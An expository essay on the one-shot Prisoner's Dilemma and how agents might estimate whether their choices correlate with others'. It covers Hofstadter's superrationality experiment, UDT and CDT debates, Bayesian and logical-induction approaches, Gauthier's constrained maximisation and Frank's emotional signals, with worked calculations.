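Another commenter tried to reproduce the advantage without any CDT agents. Suppose that all players follow UDT, but 99 per cent of them are in blue rooms and 1 per cent in red rooms. The players in red rooms might reason that they are a small group and can defect against the majority, earning 2.97 instead of 2. The commenter added that this would work only if players knew their room from the start. Players who choose a policy before learning their room's colour do best to cooperate in either room, which earns everyone 2, whereas defecting in red rooms lowers the average to 1.98. An updateless agent would therefore cooperate even after finding itself in a red room. Somebody else replied that the analogy fails when the proportions are reversed, since a UDT majority labelled "CDT" would still cooperate and a real CDT majority would not.

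One participant attributed the difference to group size. If each of two groups chooses a strategy to maximise its own members' average score, the larger group cooperates, while the smaller group defects and scores higher. Dai objected that TDT agents don't care about each other's welfare and would exploit one another if they could do so without consequences. He also pointed again to the reversed population, where the smaller group gains nothing. The group explanation fails there because CDT agents don't choose as a group, however many there are.

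The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a model in which agents start by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some of them can settle. In the three-player version of the puzzle, identical agents all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two may cooperate while it defects. All three may defect if their speeds differ enough. Kosoy described the work as unfinished and withdrew some of her earlier claims about it. But if the model is right, an agent that lowers its demands slowly can get what the CDT agent gets without following CDT. That would support Nesov's suspicion that sharing a type of decision theory doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

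The advantage may also be short-lived if payoffs determine who reproduces. Defectors earn 1 more than conditional cooperators, so the defectors' share of the population grows until conditional cooperators make up no more than a third. The conditional cooperators then start defecting too, and everyone earns 0. One commenter argued that TDT agents who foresee such a takeover would defect from the beginning. Another thought that UDT agents could always copy CDT behaviour if they cared about their evolutionary success, and that those who cooperate accept fewer descendants in return for higher payoffs now.

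None of these replies helps a person estimate how many others decide as they do, which Dai lists as a separate problem. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and inputs as text, so that its correlation with other agents is a well-defined mathematical question, but people have no such text. One reply was that people already reason this way when they urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did. However, that appeal assumes that other people's choices correlate with one's own, which an undecided builder would need to find out.

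## Where a definite belief about correlation could come from

To use the 1/3 condition, an agent needs values for x and y, and it can't get them by reading the other agent's code. It might know that the two agents share an origin, expect any good reasoner to reach the same answer, watch other agents play each other, or treat its own choice as a sample of how similar agents choose. All of these can improve its forecast of what the other agent will do, but it is harder to use them to justify a forecast that depends on the agent's own choice.

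### Hofstadter's game by post

In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter argued that reasoning alone can link the choices of people who have no contact. He wrote that a valid argument convinces every rational thinker, just as 507 divided by 13 is 39 no matter who does the division. So if reasoning leads to an answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all rational players will find it, and they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each of them is better off if all cooperate than if all defect, so cooperating must be the rational choice. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

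The first half of this argument doesn't favour cooperation. If the dominance argument is valid, every rational thinker accepts it and defects. Hofstadter gets x = 1 and y = 0 by comparing universal cooperation with universal defection before anyone knows which choice is rational. A player who thinks the dominance argument has already shown that defection is rational has only one of those outcomes left to consider.

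Hofstadter tested twenty of his friends by letter. Each would make a single choice, which would be played against the choice of each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a lone defector would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter asked them to make as much money as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others, and to telephone their answer the same day without consulting anyone. He described them all as about equally bright. He later wished he had also told them to rely on reason alone, and that everyone had been given this instruction.

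Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors gave the dominance argument. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to using himself as a sample. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He used this same forecast for both of his options, worked out that defecting paid better against that many cooperators, and defected. Hofstadter objected that the others could do this calculation too.

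Following Hofstadter's advice to cooperate would have earned a participant more only if enough of the others reasoned the same way. Suppose that k of the nineteen others reason as the participant does and so make the same choice, that m cooperate regardless, and that the rest defect. Cooperating then earns 3(k + m) dollars and defecting earns 19 + 4m, so cooperating is better if 3k exceeds 19 + m. That takes at least seven like-minded others if nobody else cooperates, and at least nine if six others cooperate anyway. Hofstadter reports that his argument eluded nearly everyone, so k was close to zero. If his argument had persuaded just one of the fourteen defectors, that person would have earned $18 instead of $43. The experiment shows that bright people facing the same problem don't converge on one argument as they converge on 39, but it doesn't refute superrationality among people who share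 it.

Hofstadter has a good reply to anyone who hopes to exploit similar players. He compares such a player to someone who wants to attend one of two concerts and hopes that a friend with identical taste will go to the other and report back. The more alike their tastes are, the more useful the friend's report would be, but the less likely the friend is to go to the other concert. Similarly, the more a defector relies on the other players reasoning well, the less reason the defector has to expect them to choose differently.

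Players can also reason identically and still act independently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims it. Superrational players each roll a die and claim with probability 1/20, which gives a 38 per cent chance that exactly one of them does. Their policies match, but one player's roll is no evidence about another's. Superrational players have no reason to randomise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if both cooperate with probability p, each expects 2p with the standard payoffs, which is highest when p = 1.

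### Common origin and watching others play

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents can come to use similar procedures. They may share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built on the same base model. Or they may have separately reached similar solutions to similar tasks.

A shared origin doesn't determine x − y. Suppose that two copies of an AI model choose partly at random, and that both know the model cooperates in 70 per cent of such games. If their random numbers are independent, x and y are both 0.7, and the expected payoff is 2.1 for defecting and 1.1 for cooperating. If two copies of the same model, with the same training, instead choose deterministically and receive identical inputs, x is 1 and y is 0.

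Meulemans and colleagues trace such correlations to uncertainty about a common cause, so the tickle defence applies. An agent that learns what its training inclined it to do loses the part of the correlation that came from its uncertainty about that inclination.

An agent can form a belief by watching other agents play, without knowing their origins. In the 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that after seeing three games between alien species end in mutual cooperation, one would expect the same of the fourth. That forecast is reasonable, but if every player in the record cooperated, the record doesn't show how opponents behave when a player defects, so it contains no evidence about y.

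A mixed record is more informative but easy to misread. Suppose that in 100 games both players cooperate 45 times, both defect 45 times and they differ 10 times. Cooperators met another cooperator 90 per cent of the time and defectors met one 10 per cent of the time, which suggests an x − y of 0.8. But the record would be almost the same if half of the games came from a society where 95 per cent of people cooperate and half from one where 5 per cent do, with everyone choosing independently. In that case, an agent that knows which society its opponent comes from should set x equal to y.

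### One's own choice as a sample

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the other player except that both belong to a population with some rate of cooperation, and it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This report adds the following calculation, which is not taken from Hofstadter or the others.

With this uniform prior, if k of N observed choices were cooperative, the probability that the next one is cooperative is (k + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. Now let the agent see n choices by other members of the population, k of them cooperative, and count its own choice as one more. If it cooperates, the sample has k + 1 cooperative choices out of n + 1. If it defects, the sample has k out of n + 1. Therefore

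x = (k + 2)/(n + 3) and y = (k + 1)/(n + 3), so x − y = 1/(n + 3).

The difference depends only on how many choices the agent has seen, not on how many were cooperative. With no data, the difference is 1/3, so an evidential agent is indifferent under the standard payoffs. After one observation it is 1/4, so the agent should defect even if the choice it saw was cooperative.

The correlation fades as the agent observes more people, because it comes entirely from ignorance of the base rate. When the agent knows little, its own choice is a large part of its evidence about what people do, but after a hundred observations that choice adds very little.

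A known chance of running the same procedure behaves differently. Suppose there is a probability q that the other player runs the agent's own procedure and so always matches its choice, and that otherwise the other player comes from the population just described. Then

x − y = q + (1 − q)/(n + 3).

| Choices seen | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
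| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 97 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

With q = 0.4, the agent should cooperate however much data it has. With q = 0.2, it should cooperate at first, is indifferent after three observations, and should defect after that. However, the agent can't learn q from the choices of individual players, so it needs some other evidence about how the other player decides.

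### Which agents count as similar

An agent that treats its choice as a sample has to decide which population the sample comes from. The same agent may belong to the population of people, of people who know game theory, and of people who have just found Hofstadter's argument convincing. This is the reference-class problem, and the value of x − y depends on which class the agent picks. If the class is wide, the agent has plenty of data about it, so one more choice barely changes the estimate. Choices within a narrower class are more tightly linked to the agent's own, but there may be no record of how its members choose or how common they are.

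Suppose that 10 per cent of players run exactly the agent's procedure, another 30 per cent find the same arguments convincing but may weigh them differently, and the rest choose independently. If the agent treats only the first group as copies of itself, x − y is 0.1 and the agent should defect. If it treats both groups as copies, x − y is 0.4 and the agent should cooperate.

The agent can also give the second group a difference s between these extremes. The total is then 0.1 + 0.3s, and cooperation requires s to be above about 0.78. This removes the sharp boundary between similar and dissimilar agents, but the agent still has to find a value for s.

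Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends superrationality to reasoners who are similar but not copies. It considers distant agents with different values, the setting that Treutlein later modelled. If one agent gives some weight to the others' values, that is evidence that agents who reason similarly about the question also give some weight to its values. Each correlation may be weak, but a single policy can be evidence about a great many agents.

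When agents have different values and different options, they also need to know which acts correspond. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example with three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that her choice shifts the probability of Bob's corresponding choice by 0.5 but does not change the probability of Carol's. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice.

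Alice is correlated with Bob, but she expects to gain by sending money to Carol. Bob's corresponding act is then to send money to Alice, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If she sent money to Bob instead, his corresponding act would be to send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. An evidential agent therefore benefits those who think their choices are evidence about its own. Finnveden notes, drawing on Oesterheld's 2017 paper, that such one-way links must form a closed circle or an infinite line.

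### Learning the correlation

Three formal theories describe how an agent could form definite beliefs about correlation without assuming them case by case. They differ in what the agent has to observe.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The main requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that a fast program can detect, some trader could keep profiting from it forever. For distant digits of π that nobody has had time to calculate, the prices settle near 10 per cent for each possible digit.

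In a Prisoner's Dilemma, x and y come from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to combinations of two statements, "my procedure outputs cooperate" and "the other procedure outputs cooperate". Cooperation is possible if x − y is large enough. To learn how the two statements are related, the algorithm needs a mathematical description of both procedures and experience with many similar statements. An agent that doesn't know the other's code has only a range of procedures that the other might be running, so it has no single statement to assign a probability to. Logical induction explains how a reasoner can be unsure about a calculation it can describe, but it doesn't supply the description.

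An agent also collects no evidence about what accompanies acts it never performs. It could try each act at random now and then, but what it learns would depend on the source of the randomness. Suppose that two copies normally defect but each cooperates at random in 5 per cent of games. If their random numbers are independent, each copy meets cooperation 5 per cent of the time whether it cooperates or defects, so both learn that x = y. If they use the same list of random numbers, they always act alike, so they learn that x = 1 and y = 0.

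*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also drops the assumption that an agent knows every mathematical truth. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis about rewards infinitely often, and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. It therefore needs a long series of decisions and a record of its own rewards, but not the other player's code.

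Here too, timing could decide what two copies learn. If they test cooperation in the same games, each gets 2 and the promise "cooperate and you will get 2" turns out to be true, but a copy that tests cooperation while the other is defecting gets −1, and the promise turns out to be false. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about which strategies such agents can converge to when they play each other. Folk theorems usually allow a wide range of outcomes, as Tennenholtz's does for program equilibria, so they allow cooperation but don't guarantee it.

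Meulemans and colleagues give the agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour and everyone else's. When the agent considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates. If others tend to cooperate in those universes too, x is larger than y. Within any one universe, the players choose independently given the past moves, so x and y differ only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. The calculation with the uniform prior has the same structure, with rates of cooperation in place of universes.

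The prior has to contain the correlation from the start. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs about its own behaviour are independent of its beliefs about its environment, it acts just like an ordinary agent that doesn't model itself.

They derive the correlation from Occam's razor. Their preferred prior gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They show that under such a prior, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

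This doesn't show that the information is enough to justify cooperation. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to write and the instruction "use it again for the other player" takes 10. The copy is then 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as any particular unrelated program of 1,000 bits. But there are so many unrelated programs that the copy's share of the total probability could still be only about one in a thousand.

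The measure of similarity is also hard to translate into x − y. Meulemans and colleagues use mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reveals about another on average. If both players' choices are evenly balanced, an x of 2/3 and a y of 1/3 correspond to about 0.08 bits. Perfect matching corresponds to 1 bit, but so does perfect mismatching (x = 0, y = 1), where cooperating is the worse choice. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior could link an agent to others that are unlike it.

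Another result is that an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well, on average, as one that treats the same beliefs as independent. However, this average weights universes by the agent's own prior, so the result also holds for an agent whose prior exaggerates similarity.

The main theorem about play covers infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all past moves. It requires each agent's prior to give some probability to the universe the agent inhabits, including the other agents and their beliefs. This is hard to arrange. If one agent adds another's policy to its list of possibilities, its own best response may change to a policy that isn't on the other's list, and adding that policy may change the other's response in turn. Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior that avoids this loop. They then show that the agents' forecasts become accurate and that the agents settle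 into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs and play almost never contradicts those beliefs.

This theorem alone doesn't imply cooperation, because it also covers agents whose priors treat the players as independent, and two such agents can settle on permanent defection. Experience also may not correct a mistaken x − y, since an agent that cooperates in every round never tests its forecast for defection. Meulemans and colleagues point out that ordinary agents can also keep false beliefs about acts they never perform. Repeated games also involve the prospect of retaliation, so a history of cooperation in one needn't carry over to a single meeting with the same agent.

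### Faked similarity

All of these methods assume that the evidence of similarity is genuine. Suppose that 20 per cent of agents run this agent's procedure and carry some sign of it, such as a manufacturer's name, and that the rest always defect. If no defector carries the sign, anyone who has it is certain to match. If a share φ of the defectors fake the sign, the probability that an agent with the sign is genuine is

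0.2/(0.2 + 0.8φ).

This is above 1/3 only if φ is below one half, so the sign no longer justifies cooperation once half of the defectors have copied it. A sign from a trusted third party is harder to forge and raises separate questions.

A long record of similar behaviour may not help an agent tell whether the other player is its copy. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the other player is a copy, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is an imitator that will act like a copy for 1,000 rounds and then defect. Both possibilities predict the same moves for 1,000 rounds, so the probabilities don't change. If the other player is the imitator, the agent is still 99.9 per cent sure that it faces a copy just before the imitator defects. This is compatible with a theorem that Meulemans and colleagues use to limit the agent's total prediction error over its whole history, because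 the theorem still allows one large error when an unlikely possibility turns out to be true. That error may come in the round with the highest stakes.

An honest agent can also mislead others by making a familiar choice for reasons they don't expect. Hofstadter's friend who cooperated to protect his reputation chose as a superrational player would have, but he might have defected in an anonymous game.

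### Whether to look for evidence

If an agent is unsure how similar another agent is, it seems it should try to find out. Finnveden examines when an evidential decision theorist would investigate, leaving aside agents that predict or observe each other's choices. In his simplest case, two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, which gives the standard payoffs. For a small fee, each can run a test that reveals whether x − y is 0.5 or 0.1.

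Cooperating pays 3(x − y) − 1 dollars more than defecting, which is a gain of 50 cents if the test result is favourable and a loss of 70 cents if it is not. If both agents think a favourable result is 80 per cent likely, cooperating without the test is worth an expected 26 cents more than defecting. Testing and cooperating only after a favourable result is worth 40 cents more than defecting, minus the fee, so the test is worth buying for up to 14 cents. If a favourable result is only 50 per cent likely, agents that can't test should defect, but the test is worth up to 25 cents. Finnveden concludes that in symmetric cases like this, evidential agents gather evidence much as common sense suggests.

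With one-way correlations, checking your own link before deciding whether to pay can reduce your expected gain. In the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, suppose each of the three links is equally likely to be complete or absent, and a person can check any one link for 10 cents. If Alice checks her link to Bob and pays only when it exists, her expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.15, because Bob's corresponding policy is to check his link to Carol and pay Alice only when that link exists.

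Alice does better to check Carol's link to her. Bob's corresponding policy is to check Alice's link to him, which exists exactly when her choice has a bearing on his. Alice then gains 0.9 on average. Finnveden concludes that an agent should investigate which others are correlated with it from their own point of view. He calls the result wild and says it still puzzles him.

Looking at evidence can also destroy a correlation. If an agent learns its own choice before deciding, that choice can no longer vary, so it cannot correlate with the other agent's. For other evidence, Finnveden proves that the expected value of x − y stays the same if the evidence is equally likely whichever act is chosen. For example, in the test with an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result, x − y is 0.42 before the test and averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 after it.

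The example with the uniform prior breaks this condition, because the agent's own cooperation makes it more likely that the next player it observes cooperated. The agent's x − y therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/4 after one observation, whatever it sees. Suppose cooperation gives the other player 4 instead of 3, so the threshold is 1/4. The agent would then cooperate without looking at any data but defect after seeing two choices, and it knows this beforehand. If the other player makes the same decision about whether to look, an evidential agent may prefer that neither looks. Finnveden lists the loss of correlations as one reason such agents might avoid information.

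The correlation must also hold for the decision the agent is actually making. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them, either one that always defects or an updateless one. Cooperating costs $1 and gives the other side $10. Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob will submit an updateless program, whose choice would almost certainly match that of her own updateless program. But she thinks her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob will choose or what it will do. So she submits the defector, although her updateless program would have had good reason to cooperate. For an evidential builder, the relevant correlation is between the builders, as in the 2009 dispute.

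### Probabilities too vague to act on

Someone could accept all of this and still think that nobody has a definite enough belief about x − y to use it. An agent chooses only once, so its choice tests at most one of x and y. Two people who agree about everything that happens can still disagree about what would have accompanied the other choice.

Finnveden distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Alice may not know which algorithm Bob uses, which is an ordinary factual question. Or she may know all she will ever know about both algorithms and still be unsure what conditional probabilities they justify. He calls the second kind logical or even philosophical uncertainty, and notes that existing formal methods don't cover philosophical uncertainty.

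The uniform prior illustrates how much the answer can depend on an arbitrary starting point. It belongs to a standard family of priors, the beta distributions, which have two positive parameters a and b. For any of them,

x − y = 1/(n + 1 + a + b).

The uniform prior has a = b = 1. With no data, the difference can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on which prior in the family the agent picks, so the agent can justify either choice. After n observations, the difference is below 1/(n + 1) for every prior in the family. After two observations it is therefore below 1/3, and defecting is the better choice under all of them, unless the agent has a separate reason to think that the other player runs its procedure. Priors with two sharp peaks, like the one for families of generous and selfish siblings, can require more observations before defecting becomes the better choice.

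An agent that can only say that x − y lies between 0.1 and 0.6 could average over its uncertainty. The expected payoff from cooperating rises in proportion to x − y, so an agent that maximises expected payoff needs only the mean. If it gives equal weight to 0.1 and 0.6, the mean is 0.35 and it should cooperate. But 0.35 is less than 0.02 above the threshold, a margin that is hard to rely on when the weights are guesses. A more cautious agent might cooperate only if the whole range lies above the threshold. However, defecting gives up the gains from cooperation whenever the true value is high, so it isn't a neutral default.

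Vagueness does less harm when the other player's cooperation is worth much more than the gain from defecting. In Lewis's million-dollar version of the game, x − y has to exceed only 0.001, so a range from 0.01 to 0.6 is good enough. Raising the stakes doesn't help if the range extends below zero, because an agent that can't rule out opponents who tend to do the opposite of what it does may be unsure whether its cooperation is evidence for or against the other player's cooperation.

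## Recognising another agent's disposition imperfectly

People rarely know exactly how someone else decides, but they often have an impression of whether that person can be trusted. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that such impressions can make conditional cooperation rational even in a game played once.

### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier compares straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself given what it expects others to do, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others of its own kind when it expects to benefit, and otherwise defects. Gauthier is arguing against the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him.

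Gauthier starts with transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (2020) describes this part of the book as a contest between two arguments. One favours straightforward maximisers because defecting gets an agent more whatever the others do. Gauthier rejects it because the others respond to the disposition they see. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when it meets another, while a straightforward maximiser gets 0. Dai's case for building a defector therefore doesn't apply to transparent agents.

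Gauthier thinks that real people are "translucent", rather than transparent or opaque, so others can judge their dispositions with some accuracy but without certainty. Constrained maximisers will therefore sometimes fail to recognise each other and sometimes cooperate with a defector.

Suppose that a share f of the population are constrained maximisers and the rest always defect. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser that meets a defector mistakes it for one of its own kind with probability e, and then cooperates alone. The average payoffs are:

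- **Constrained maximiser:** 2fm − (1 − f)e
- **Defector:** 3fe

The constrained maximiser does better if

m/e > 3/2 + (1 − f)/(2f).

| Share of constrained maximisers (f) | m/e must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 |

For example, if f is 0.5, m is 0.6 and e is 0.2, constrained maximisers earn 0.5 and defectors 0.3. If e rises to 0.3, both earn 0.45. The ratio of m to e must exceed 3/2 even when defectors are very rare, because a lone defector gets 3 whenever a constrained maximiser misjudges it.

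This condition generalises x − y > 1/3. Being a constrained maximiser rather than a defector raises the probability that the other player cooperates from fe to fm. A constrained maximiser also cooperates with probability fm + (1 − f)e, and cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1. The disposition therefore gives a higher expected payoff than defecting if the increase in the other player's probability of cooperating is more than a third of the agent's own probability of cooperating. For an agent that always cooperates, the latter probability is 1, which gives the original condition.

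The calculation leaves out one kind of mistake. One constrained maximiser may recognise another without being recognised in return, so the first cooperates and the second defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this possibility to Gauthier's argument. With the payoffs used here, the addition helps constrained maximisers as a group. If each independently recognises the other 80 per cent of the time, both do so in 64 per cent of meetings and only one does in 32 per cent. The one-sided meetings give 3 to the defector and −1 to the cooperator, an average of 1, compared with 0 in Gauthier's version. Counting them has the same effect as raising m from 0.64 to 0.8.

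Franssen also objects, more seriously, that the argument may apply only to a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation takes f as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, f depends on what they choose. With m/e at 3, constrained maximisers do better than defectors when they make up more than a quarter of the population, and worse when they make up less. Universal constraint and universal defection are therefore both stable, and the argument doesn't show which one a group of rational choosers should expect. Constrained maximisers who knew they were too rare would stop cooperating, as Gauthier's definition allows, and would then earn 0 like everyone else.

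### What there is to recognise

Gauthier considers only two dispositions, straightforward and constrained maximisation, and Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, objects that he leaves out others. An agent could also cooperate with everyone, or cooperate with straightforward maximisers and defect against constrained ones. Once these dispositions are included, the original two are incomplete, because nobody has specified how they apply to agents with the new ones.

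No list of dispositions can include every possible way of responding to the dispositions on it. Suppose a list gives each disposition's response to every disposition on the list, including itself. We can then define a new disposition that treats each listed one in the opposite way to how that one treats itself. For example, if DupocBot is on the list and cooperates with itself, the new disposition defects against DupocBot. The new disposition differs from every listed one in at least one response, so it was missing from the list. Players therefore can't observe each other's strategies perfectly and also be free to respond to them in every possible way. Program equilibrium avoids the problem by admitting only strategies that can be written as programs.

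In Wärneryd's solution, players see only which class the other's strategy belongs to. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and each strategy specifies a response to each class. Class A contains the strategy that always cooperates and the one that cooperates only with class A. Class B contains the strategy that always defects and the one that cooperates only with class B. If both players cooperate only with class A, each gets 2. A player that switches to always cooperating still gets 2, because the other can't see the difference. If a player switches to either strategy in class B, the other defects and the switching player gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither player can tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one.

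An agent doesn't need to recognise exact copies of itself. According to Wärneryd, it needs information about what the other agent plans to do against a cooperator. This is much less than the full text of the other agent's procedure, but it still concerns a specific response rather than a general trait such as kindness.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* reconstructs Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with others who have it, because it brings the highest payoff an agent can realistically get in dealings with them. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

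Critics object to the second step. Suppose two constrained maximisers have met and correctly recognised each other. Each has already secured the other's cooperation by being recognised, and can now gain 1 by defecting. The benefit of having the disposition doesn't show that following it is still beneficial at this point. An orthodox theorist may doubt even the first step, because an agent who foresees that cooperating will be irrational may be unable to sincerely intend to cooperate.

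Gauthier replies that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. An agent that would defect at the last moment was never a constrained maximiser, and others would have had some chance of noticing. So it can't keep the benefits of the disposition while planning to abandon it.

The reply works well against an agent that plans in advance to defect, but less well against one that changes its mind after the other agent has judged it. Its reasoning also applies to threats. Someone might benefit from a reputation for carrying out threats at any cost to themselves. If one of their threats fails to deter anybody, Gauthier's principle seems to make it rational to carry it out, even though doing so now harms everyone. CDT separates the question of which disposition to acquire from the question of which act to choose. In Newcomb's problem, it can recommend becoming an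 agent that takes one box without agreeing that taking one box is the better act. The dispute makes no practical difference for a program that can't depart from its code, but it does for people, because they can reconsider.

### Signals that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) offers a way around this objection. He argued that emotions commit people to acts that aren't in their material interest. Suppose someone would feel guilty about cheating a partner and would give up more than 1 to avoid that guilt. Defecting against a cooperator then leaves them worse off by their own standards, so they have no reason to change their mind. Their preferences don't form a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the money payoffs do.

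Such a person still needs others to know how they feel. Frank argued that emotions show in the face, voice and body in ways that are hard to fake. As Wärneryd notes, the psychologist Paul Ekman found that liars tend to give themselves away through facial expressions they can't consciously control.

Cooperators can rely on such signs only if they are hard to fake. Suppose nearly everyone is an honest cooperator and trusts anyone who shows the right signs. An honest person gets a payoff of 2, and a defector who fakes the signs gets 3 minus the loss from faking. With these payoffs, honesty is the better choice only if that loss is greater than 1.

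Frank also considered the effort of checking the signs and concluded that cooperators and defectors would coexist. Suppose checking lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 and always reveals the other's type. Cooperators do better to check if defectors make up more than 10 per cent of the population, and defectors earn nothing from those who do. Below 10 per cent, checking isn't worth the effort, and defectors prosper. The population settles at 10 per cent defectors, with about 63 per cent of the cooperators trusting everyone and the rest checking. Cooperators and defectors then both earn 1.7.

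Wärneryd doubts that evolution would produce reliable signs. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than any of them, and its descendants would multiply. Frank's theory therefore needs a sign that can't appear without the emotion, and it is hard to be sure that this will remain true of any particular sign.

Evidence suggests that people can predict to some extent whether others will cooperate. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) reports Frank's finding that subjects who talked for 30 minutes before a Prisoner's Dilemma predicted each other's choices quite accurately. About 84 per cent made the same choice they predicted the other player would make. After only 10 minutes of talk, predictions were less accurate and cooperation was less common. The paper also cites an analysis of 37 experiments in which communication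 raised cooperation by roughly 40 per cent.

Data from a television game show are less encouraging. After talking for several minutes, two contestants each chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they split the money; if only one defected, the defector took all of it; if both defected, neither got anything. Contestants cooperated 42 per cent of the time, and both cooperated in 21 per cent of games, so 50 per cent of cooperators met a cooperator, compared with about 36 per cent of defectors. This difference of 14 percentage points is well below 1/3. It was also too small to make cooperation more profitable than defection on the show, where cooperators took home about 25 per cent of the money on average and defectors 36 per cent. In a similar show, promises to cooperate predicted cooperation when contestants volunteered them, but not when the host had asked for them.

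### Learning a strategy in conversation

Bachi and colleagues turn the ideas of Gauthier and Frank into a formal game. Each player picks a strategy and then talks to the other. During the conversation, each learns the other's strategy with probability p, independently of whether the other learns theirs. A player who doesn't learn the other's strategy learns nothing, so neither ever gets a false impression.

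In their main strategy, which they call "nice", a player that learns the other's strategy cooperates if it is the same as its own and defects if it isn't. A player that learns nothing cooperates with some probability q. If both players use this strategy, each cooperates with probability

P = p + (1 − p)q

and earns 2P on average. A player who switches to always defecting meets cooperation only when the other has learned nothing and cooperates anyway, so it earns 3(1 − p)q. The nice strategy is an equilibrium as long as it pays at least as much as defecting, which simplifies to

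P ≤ 3p.

If p is at least 1/3, both players can cooperate every time. If p is 0.2, each can cooperate at most 60 per cent of the time, by setting q at 0.5. They then both cooperate in 36 per cent of games, and each earns 1.2 on average. Being nice rather than always defecting raises the other player's chance of cooperating by p, and, as in Gauthier's case, this increase must be at least a third of one's own chance of cooperating.

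Gauthier's constrained maximisers defect when they are unsure, which corresponds to q = 0. In this game, this can be an equilibrium however small p is, because a player that never receives a false impression never cooperates with a defector (in Gauthier's terms, e = 0). If players can receive false impressions, a small chance of recognition may not be enough to sustain the equilibrium.

Another limitation is that the nice strategy, like CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact match. A player with q = 1/2 and a player with q = 1/3 defect if they recognise each other, although both are nice. The players also can't change their strategies once they start talking, so the game assumes the commitment that Gauthier's critics question.

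### Translucent players

In 2013, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed a theory of players who can change their minds, but whose change other players might detect. In their theory, a player's beliefs about the other players can depend on both the act it intended and the act it switches to. Standard game theory assumes that these beliefs stay the same when a player considers switching.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply this to people who intend to cooperate. A player believes that if it switches to defection, the other will notice with probability α and defect in response. Otherwise the other cooperates with probability β. The two values needed for the familiar condition are therefore

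x = β and y = β(1 − α).

The difference x − y is αβ, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

αβ ≥ 1/3.

The full version of *Translucent Players* (2018) proves this for any cost c and benefit b, with c/b in place of 1/3. When c/b is 1/3, a player who thinks there is an even chance of being caught should cooperate only if it otherwise expects cooperation with a probability of at least 2/3. If α, the chance of being caught, is below 1/3, even complete trust in the other player isn't enough. Trust matters because a player who expects defection anyway loses nothing by being caught. In Daley and Sadowski's model of magical thinking, by contrast, x − y doesn't depend on how trusting the player is.

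A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning. If a guilty look makes the other player defect, the switch causes the defection, so the argument doesn't need a logical correlation. But the other player must notice the look before choosing, so the two choices are not independent, unlike in the usual game.

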